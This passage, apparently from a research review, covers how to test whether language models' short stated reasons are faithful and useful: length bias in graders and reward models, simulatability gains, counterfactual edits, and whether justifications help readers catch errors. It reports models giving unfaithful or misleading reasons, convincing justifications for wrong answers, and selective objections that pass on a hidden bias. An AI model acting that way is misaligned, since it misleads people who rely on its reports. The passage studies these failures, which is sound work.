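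These higher figures are close to the best possible for one-word attributions. With only two labels, removing a word reverses the verdict if it pushes the probability of the original label below one half. If removing any single word can do that, removing the most influential one will. About two-thirds of the verdicts therefore had no one-word reason that could pass the test, perhaps because several words supported the same label. A score of 12.4% is still poor, but it should be compared with 34.2% rather than 100%.

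Doi and colleagues trained each model on 50,000 such examples, mixed with 10,000 from its original training so that it would not lose other skills. On new texts, one-word scores rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, style and task. Training the models on correct verdicts instead improved scores little or not at all in most cases, so practice at the task can't account for the gains.

The next question was whether a model trained on one-word reasons would also write better longer ones. Doi and colleagues changed the prompt to allow any number of words. These are the results for the social media posts:

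| Model and style | One word, before training | One word, after | Any number of words, before training | Any number of words, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, attribution | 12.0% | 30.0% | 21.6% | 45.1% |
| 7B, redaction | 10.2% | 27.1% | 7.4% | 15.4% |
| 7B, counterfactual | 17.3% | 24.1% | 24.6% | 23.1% |
| 13B, attribution | 14.0% | 25.5% | 23.4% | 43.5% |
| 13B, redaction | 11.0% | 20.4% | 12.5% | 17.4% |
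| 13B, counterfactual | 30.3% | 59.5% | 34.5% | 49.7% |

Five of the six scores for longer reasons improved. But a model that lists five words is more likely to reverse its verdict than one that lists two, even if it picks them badly. Training could have raised these scores just by changing how many words the models listed.

Doi and colleagues therefore grouped the explanations by word count, from one to five, and compared the models before and after training within each group. Only the attribution style, in which the model lists important words, improved consistently at every count. The benefit of one-word training carries over to these longer lists, but much less clearly to longer redactions and edits. Improvements in the attribution style also carried over best to new tasks. After training on social media posts, the 13B model's score rose by 7.2 points on sentence pairs and 4.4 points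 on news topics.

None of these explanations resembles a sentence such as "I denied the loan because of the applicant's debts". A list of words doesn't state how those words affected the verdict, so the study can't show whether training would make explanations in ordinary sentences more faithful.

The most faithful style of explanation differed between models in Madsen and colleagues' earlier tests on film reviews. Llama 2 was most faithful when it rewrote the review to reverse its verdict, Mistral when it listed important words, and Falcon 40B when it blacked out words. An auditor using only one style could therefore have ranked the three models differently from an auditor using another.

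### How length affects people and models who grade reasons

Instead of editing inputs, some evaluators ask people or other models to rate explanations. These ratings measure plausibility more than faithfulness, and length can affect them too.

In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people classified news articles, saw a GPT model's label and explanation, and could then change their answer. They changed 19.89% of their decisions after a detailed explanation and 7.53% after a brief one. The odds of a change were about three times as high with detailed explanations, although the confidence interval is wide (about 1.4 to 6.9) because only 51 decisions changed. For some articles, the model's label also differed between the two conditions, so some people may have responded to a different label rather than to a longer explanation.

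Models that grade answers vary in how much they prefer longer ones. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that GPT-4 tended to favour longer answers over shorter ones of similar quality. To separate length from quality, *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared short answers with padded versions of the same answers, and complete answers with shorter ones that were cut off.

Three of the five judges favoured padding, with scores between +0.24 and +0.44, where zero means no preference. Claude slightly disfavoured it, at −0.12. These four judges all chose the complete answer over the truncated one at least 88% of the time, so the three that favoured padding could still detect missing content.

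*Reward models*, which score answers during the training of other models, can have the opposite preference. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested how often five of them chose a correct solution to a school arithmetic problem over an incorrect one:

| Reward model | Accuracy when the correct solution was concise | Accuracy when it was verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
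| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa was much more accurate when the correct solution was verbose than when it was concise, but the other four models were less accurate. After a correction for length, DeBERTa's accuracy was about 46% in both cases, no better than guessing, so its advantage on verbose solutions came almost entirely from their length. The correction raised the other models' accuracy on verbose solutions and barely changed it on concise ones.

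These judges and reward models compared full answers, not one-sentence reasons, so the size of the bias may differ for short reasons. Its direction is also uncertain, so an auditor should measure the bias for the particular grader. One way is to pad reasons the grader has already scored, without adding content, and see whether the scores change.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) put explanations into prompts as examples for a model to learn from and found no clear relationship between their length and how much they helped. The models' explanations of their own answers were often the longest but generally helped no more than those from people or other models. The comparison did not separate the effect of length from the effect of the explanation's source.

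### Which comparisons need matched length

Mention rates, phi and graders' scores can support a claim that one model's reasons are more faithful than another's only if the reasons are matched in length. The same applies to comparisons between prompts, or between a model before and after training. The auditor has to count the words in the reasons, because models given the same instruction may write different amounts. When asked to be concise, one may write 10 words and another 40.

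*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* describes two ways of correcting for length when a model grades answers. An evaluator can estimate the effect of length with a regression and subtract it, or compare answers of similar length. Subtraction can reverse a conclusion. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), concise answers appeared more faithful than verbose ones before a correction for length, and less faithful after it. "Faithful" there means that retrieved documents supported the answer, not that a reason described the basis of a verdict, but phi could be misleading in the same way. Subtraction is also less certain than matching when one set of answers is nearly always longer than the other, because it has to estimate how answers would score at lengths they seldom have.

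Even when two models give reasons of the same length, phi can rank the wrong one higher. Models with identical mention rates can get very different scores if one model's verdicts are easier to change, just as the short reasons in the loan example scored 0.15 with one set of edits and 0.33 with another. An auditor who compares models with phi should therefore also report t, f and the share of impactful edits.

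Reasons don't need to be matched for length when the question is about one system as people use it. If a bank sends applicants five-word reasons, the auditor needs to know how often those reasons mention what changed the decision. If the auditor shortened or lengthened them to match another bank's letters, the auditor would be scoring reasons that no applicant receives.

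## Using short reasons to predict and check verdicts

A stated reason can be informative even if it leaves out part of the basis for a verdict. Suppose a model rejects an applicant partly because of writing style but gives only "high debt relative to income" as its reason. If debt also affects the model's decisions, a reader can still use that reason to predict that the model is more likely to approve an applicant with smaller debts. An auditor can measure how much the reasons improve such predictions without first working out everything that influenced the verdicts.

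### Measuring what a reason adds

The test uses pairs of related cases. A *predictor*, who can be a loan officer or another language model, sees one loan application, the model's verdict on it and a second application. The predictor guesses the verdict on the second application, once without the stated reason for the first verdict and once with it. The auditor then compares the guesses with the model's actual verdicts:

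`simulatability gain = accuracy with reasons − accuracy without reasons`

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is nine points. A predictor who started at 95% could never gain that much, so the *normalised* version divides the gain by the largest possible improvement:

`normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)`

Here the normalised gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Over 100 pairs, the predictor's errors fall from 30 to 21. This is a net figure, so the reasons might have corrected 15 errors and caused 6 new ones. If accuracy had fallen from 70% to 64%, the normalised gain would be −20%, and the reasons would have caused more errors than they corrected.

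The score depends on which pairs the auditor chooses. If the second application differs only in the applicant's phone number, the predictor can guess the verdict without seeing a reason. If the second application is for a business loan in another country, the reason for the first verdict may not help.

### Results from 18 models

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measured these gains for 18 models from five families, using seven datasets on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, staff turnover, bank marketing and traffic dilemmas in which someone must die. For all but the dilemmas, the researchers turned rows of data into short descriptions and paired each person with another real person who differed in at most two recorded features. Using real cases avoids the odd sentences produced by inserting random adjectives, and it lets two factors change together.

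Each model gave a two-option verdict and an explanation, in random order. Five models then served as predictors for 7,000 pairs. The explanations of all 18 models improved the predictions, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11.0% to 36.5% after normalising. The table shows the smallest and largest members of each family, plus Gemma 3 4B, which had the highest score:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
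|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% |
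| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Scores rose with every increase in size among the six Qwen 3 models. Gemma 3 improved sharply between one and four billion parameters and then levelled off, and the proprietary families showed no clear trend. Giving a model more hidden reasoning raised the score of Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly and made no measurable difference to that of GPT-5.2.

Part of the remaining error comes from the models' inconsistency, which no explanation could remove. The researchers ran two models repeatedly and calculated that a predictor that always knew the model's most common verdict would achieve a normalised gain of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The explanations therefore produced about 46% and 38% of the possible improvement, respectively.

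The normalised gain depended more on the task than on the model. Averaged over all models, it was 42.8% for diabetes but 6.0% for the traffic dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse (Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%). In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and gave as its reason a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

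In 5% to 15% of pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. The researchers call these explanations "highly misleading", but an explanation counts even if all five predictors would also have been wrong without it. If a model's verdict on the second case was close to random, all five could be wrong even if the explanation didn't mislead them.

Predictors were misled more often when the two people in an income question differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. The researchers conclude that models mostly struggle to describe the relevant factors and are not hiding social bias. The test could miss such bias, though, because an effect of three percentage points, typical of those that *Biases in the Blind Spot* found in hiring and lending, would change too few verdicts to stand out.

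These explanations were also much longer than a typical reason field, averaging 135 words for the Qwen 3 models. The Qwen 3 explanations helped predictors more than the same models' hidden reasoning, which averaged 722 words, perhaps because the relevant factors are harder to find in the longer text. These results don't show whether a single sentence would keep most of the benefit.

### Whether the reason reveals the model or the task

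A stated reason might improve predictions only because it teaches the predictor about the task. For example, a predictor who knows little about lending could learn from "high debt relative to income" that lenders care about debt, but could also learn this from a textbook. The improvement would then show that the model follows ordinary lending practice, not that it can report how it decided.

The explanations may also have helped by making the first verdict seem less likely to change. Without them, the predictors wrongly expected a change in 17% to 39% of the pairs where the verdict stayed the same. With them, that fell to 12% to 20%. If verdicts stayed the same in two-thirds of all pairs, this drop would by itself account for at least three-quarters of each predictor's gain. Any confident defence of the first verdict might have the same effect.

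The best reply comes from an experiment in the same study. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had reached the same verdict. If explanations helped only by teaching the task or defending the verdict, the replacements should have worked equally well. They did slightly worse in every family:

| Family explained | Normalised gain, own explanations | Normalised gain, other families' explanations |
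|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

One pair of cases shows where the advantage comes from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized her short time at the company, while Claude's emphasized her low salary, junior position, age and education. In the second case, the employee had more education and a longer time at the company, and the two models disagreed. All five predictors were right when given the model's own explanation and wrong when given the other model's.

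The experiment refutes the claim that any explanation would do, but it supports a weaker version of that objection, because explanations from other model families gave about nine-tenths of the benefit. A model's own explanations did better by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain, which is only about half a point to one point of raw accuracy.

The researchers attribute this advantage to privileged self-knowledge. Rereading hidden reasoning can't fully account for it, because the Gemma 3 models have no hidden reasoning and still showed a small advantage. But a model could also have a settled opinion, such as that new employees tend to leave, which shapes both its verdicts and its explanations. Its explanation would then be informative about the model even if the model never examined how it reached this verdict. The comparison also favored the model's own explanations, since the other model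 was justifying its own verdict, not trying to explain the first model's. An outsider who had studied hundreds of the model's earlier verdicts might have done better.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared models' own reasons with *feature attributions*, which rank parts of the input by how much altering them changes the model's answer. They put the top-ranked part into a fixed sentence, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", so that a predictor could read it like any other explanation.

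Three models with seven or eight billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted how each would answer another question about the same passage, in 1,204 pairs. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the share of exactly correct predictions:

| Explanation | Average gain | Range across the three models |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 21.5 points | 18.4 to 24.0 |
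| Most influential sentence | 13.8 points | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8.6 points | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Concise reason after the answer | 3.5 points | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten as one fluent sentence | 2.1 points | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential words alone | −0.3 points | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The concise reason given after the answer is the closest match to a record that states the verdict first, and it helped only a little. Fluency didn't help, since the smoothly rewritten attributions did far worse than the clumsy template that quoted a whole sentence.

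The large gain from step-by-step reasoning seems to come mostly from information about the passage. When GPT-5-mini used the Llama model's reasoning to predict Llama's own answers, the gain was 24.0 points. When it used the same text to predict the other two models' answers, the gain still averaged 18.2 points. In one case, the model wrote in its reasoning that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. GPT-5-mini then correctly predicted that the model would decline to say when the Eastern office was founded. It had earlier guessed 1890. That information about the passage is nearly enough to predict the second answer, regardless of why the model gave its first.

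An auditor who only needs to forecast verdicts may not care why explanations help. But a well-informed predictor has less to learn from general remarks about the task, just as an experienced loan officer would probably gain less from "high debt relative to income" than a newcomer would. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the two strongest predictors gained about 5 points from the explanations, while the other three gained 11 or 12.

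### Reasons that name a testable change

A model can also state its reason as a prediction about itself, such as "I would approve this application if the debts fell from 40,000 to 10,000." The auditor makes that edit and runs the application again. This check doesn't require a predictor to interpret the reason or software to decide whether it mentions the right word.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* tested this with film reviews and with pairs of sentences whose logical relation the model had to judge. Each of ten models labelled a text, edited it as little as possible to try to change that label, and then labelled the new version. Larger models succeeded more often, but success also depended on how the request was worded.

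Of three methods for prompting a model to edit a text so that its verdict changes, keeping the model's original answer in the conversation had the highest success rate in 12 of 20 combinations of model and task. In another method, the model identified the main grounds for its verdict before editing. Its edits were then smaller, and more of them fell in passages that human annotators had marked as evidence, but they changed the verdict less often and so were a poorer guide to what the verdict depended on.

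A successful edit is limited evidence of self-knowledge, because a capable model can succeed by knowing how reviews work. For example, changing "a wonderful film" to "a dreadful film" would reverse almost any model's label. The researchers compared the edits with human annotations but not with edits proposed by other models. The second comparison, like the swapped explanations, would show whether a model has any advantage in predicting its own verdicts.

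An edit can also change the verdict as predicted and still mislead, if a smaller edit would have been enough. Suppose the model approves the loan at debts of 10,000, as it predicted, but would also have approved it at 30,000. An applicant who trusted the reason would repay 20,000 more than necessary. The auditor should therefore test smaller changes as well as the one the model named.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to behaviour that nobody planted. The software draws 30 responses to each of many thousands of prompts. An investigating model then looks for something unexpected, proposes causes, and tests them with 5 to 15 edits.

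In one investigation, Gemma 3 27B described the call `randomNum(10, 2)` in a short program as returning numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. The function's parameters were named `max` and `min`, which suggest a range, but the code used them differently. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses with those names, and in 1 of 30 when the parameters were named `a` and `b`.

Karvonen and colleagues score only claims about particular edits, and do not treat the investigator's written explanation as true, however convincing it is. A claim that an edit matters counts as true if the edit shifted the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the shift was 15 points or less. They leave out cases in between.

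When tested with these claims, none of three tools that read a model's activations helped a predictor do better than it did by reading the conversation alone. The tools' outputs often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour but almost never connected them. One tool's outputs explicitly stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. By contrast, even an inaccurate stated reason names a cause that an auditor can test.

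Models can also learn to answer questions about whether such an edit would change their own behaviour. Their predictions improved after training on the results of earlier experiments, and the improvement carried over to hints in exam questions, which the training had not included. Training models to write open-ended explanations gave weaker and less consistent results.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that a yes-or-no prediction has little value to someone who can run the edit. An open-ended reason could be more useful because it might point to a cause the auditor had not considered. In the loan example, "the letter is careless" would be worth having even if it were right only one time in five, since the auditor could check it easily.

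### Scoring the quality of a reason

Some evaluators instead judge whether the reason is a good one for the verdict. A correct verdict can come with a poor reason, as when a model denies a bad loan because the applicant's surname is long. A model that misreads a debt and wrongly denies a good loan may still give a reason that looks entirely sound.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, scored reasons in a task where the correct reason was known. The researchers planted an error, such as an invented fact or a missing qualification, in one answer of each pair. Seven models each chose the better answer and gave a brief reason. When a model chose correctly, another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged whether the reason identified the error or merely restated the verdict.

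Scoring only the correct verdicts can flatter a weak model. On 245 hard items, GPT-4o-mini's rationales passed 75.0% of the time, ahead of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. But GPT-4o-mini chose the right answer in only about 27% of cases. Li and colleagues therefore also report a joint rate:

`right verdict with a supporting reason = share of right verdicts × share of those with a supporting reason`

This gives 20.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 89.7% of verdicts right and an 85.7% pass rate for its rationales, gets 76.9%.

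The pass rates are too uncertain to rank the models. The 95% interval runs from 25% to 100% for GPT-4o-mini and from 57% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These intervals are consistent with samples of about four and seven rationales, but the joint rate applies the pass rates to all 245 items. Li and colleagues call the measure exploratory. The two joint rates differ widely mainly because the models' verdicts differ in accuracy, which was measured on much more data.

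The evaluator agreed with a human annotator on 91.7% of 120 rationales, and it erred only by rejecting rationales that the annotator accepted. However, the annotator could see the evaluator's labels, which probably raised the agreement.

A rationale passes if it correctly says what is wrong with the losing answer, even if that is not why the model rejected it. A model could choose the first answer because of its position and only then find the planted error in the second. The joint rate would count this as a success. It also leaves out convincing rationales for wrong verdicts, because it scores rationales only when the verdict is correct.

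### Whether reasons help readers catch errors

A convincing reason for a wrong verdict matters most when someone is deciding whether to accept the verdict. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite several studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. They borrow the term *adversarial helpfulness* for explanations that make an incorrect answer look correct.

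Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measure whether a justification helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. Simple accuracy is a poor measure. If a model is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts everything is also right 90% of the time and catches no errors. Zhu and colleagues therefore sort the cases by whether the answer was right and whether a rater judged it correctly before seeing the justification. They then average the accuracy with the justification across the four groups. In this invented example, a careful reader scores 70% and a reader who accepts everything scores 50%:

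| Model's answer | Judgment without the justification | Careful reader's accuracy with it | Accuracy if the reader accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted | 40% | 0% |
| Wrong | Rejected | 80% | 0% |
| Right | Rejected | 70% | 100% |
| Right | Accepted | 90% | 100% |
| Average | | 70% | 50% |

Zhu and colleagues asked 19 students to judge answers to 40 competition mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's working. With only 152 judgments in each condition, the 2.7-point fall could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the working helped. Language models acting as raters did benefit from seeing the working, which raised their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%. However, they reached 85.0% without it if they could reason for themselves first. The models seem to have benefited from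 the working because they had not yet reasoned through the problems themselves.

More accurate models tended to get lower scores on this measure. In Tulu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, a round of *direct preference optimisation* (training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers) also made errors harder to catch. Among wrong arithmetic answers that a rater had accepted at first, the share that the rater rejected after reading the justification fell from 71.7% to 60.2%.

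Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes the justifications for wrong answers more fluent, which removes clues that the answers are wrong. Another explanation is that a better model no longer makes the obvious mistakes. Its remaining errors are on harder questions, and readers would find them harder to catch even if the writing had not changed. Sorting cases by the rater's first judgment accounts for some of this difference in difficulty, but probably not all.

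Changing only the presentation of justifications helped little. The researchers rewrote them as numbered steps, in a more professional style, or in simpler language, and each change lowered the scores for school arithmetic. Hedged wording also failed to help, because the models' confidence poorly predicted which answers were wrong.

New information did help. For mathematics, a model compared the justification with alternative solutions to the same problem and added a warning where they conflicted, which raised scores by 0.02 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones, which raised scores by 0.03 to 0.09.

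These were full justifications, and a five-word reason gives a reader even less to check. Suppose the model has misread a debt of 4,000 as 40,000. A loan officer who reads only "High debt relative to income" can't see the mistake without reopening the file. The slightly longer "Debt of 40,000 on an income of 50,000" would let anyone who knows the true figure spot the error at once.

### Usefulness and faithfulness

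Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that researchers should judge explanations partly by their *actionability*, meaning how well they help people make informed decisions and take effective action. They doubt that the usual tests can establish faithfulness in language models, because the answers are unstable and a model may ignore the input and rely on what it already knows. Some models still predict a sentiment after researchers delete every word that expresses one. Edited text may also contain artificial patterns that a model can exploit.

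They propose that decision-makers treat a model's reasons as arguments to evaluate, not as reports of how it reached its conclusion. A medical model could set out the evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the choice to the doctor. Several models could present different sides. "High debt relative to income" would then be a claim about the applicant, which a loan officer could check against the file whether or not debt influenced the model's verdict.

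Herrewijnen and colleagues call actionability a complement to faithfulness, and hold that an unfaithful explanation is unsafe to act on. The two positions are compatible if the reader's task decides which standard applies. For example, a loan officer who makes her own decision needs a sound argument, while an applicant who wants the same model to approve him next time needs to know what determined its decision.

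Even the loan officer has a reason to care about faithfulness, because a model can be selective about when it makes a sound argument. Suppose 100 informal applications and 100 formal ones describe identical finances, with debts that a reasonable lender could accept or refuse. The model objects to the debts in 60 of the informal applications and 40 of the formal ones. Every objection is true and relevant, but if the officer refuses each applicant the model objects to, she will reproduce its bias without noticing. She could discover the bias only by comparing the model's reasons across many applications, as a test of faithfulness does.

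Whether short reasons help readers also has to be tested separately. In the mathematics study, students who saw the working judged the answers no better. Results may also depend on the reader's expertise. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that technical language can convince a layperson where a doctor would recognise flawed reasoning. A bank that wants to know whether short reasons help its loan officers therefore has to test the reasons on loan officers.
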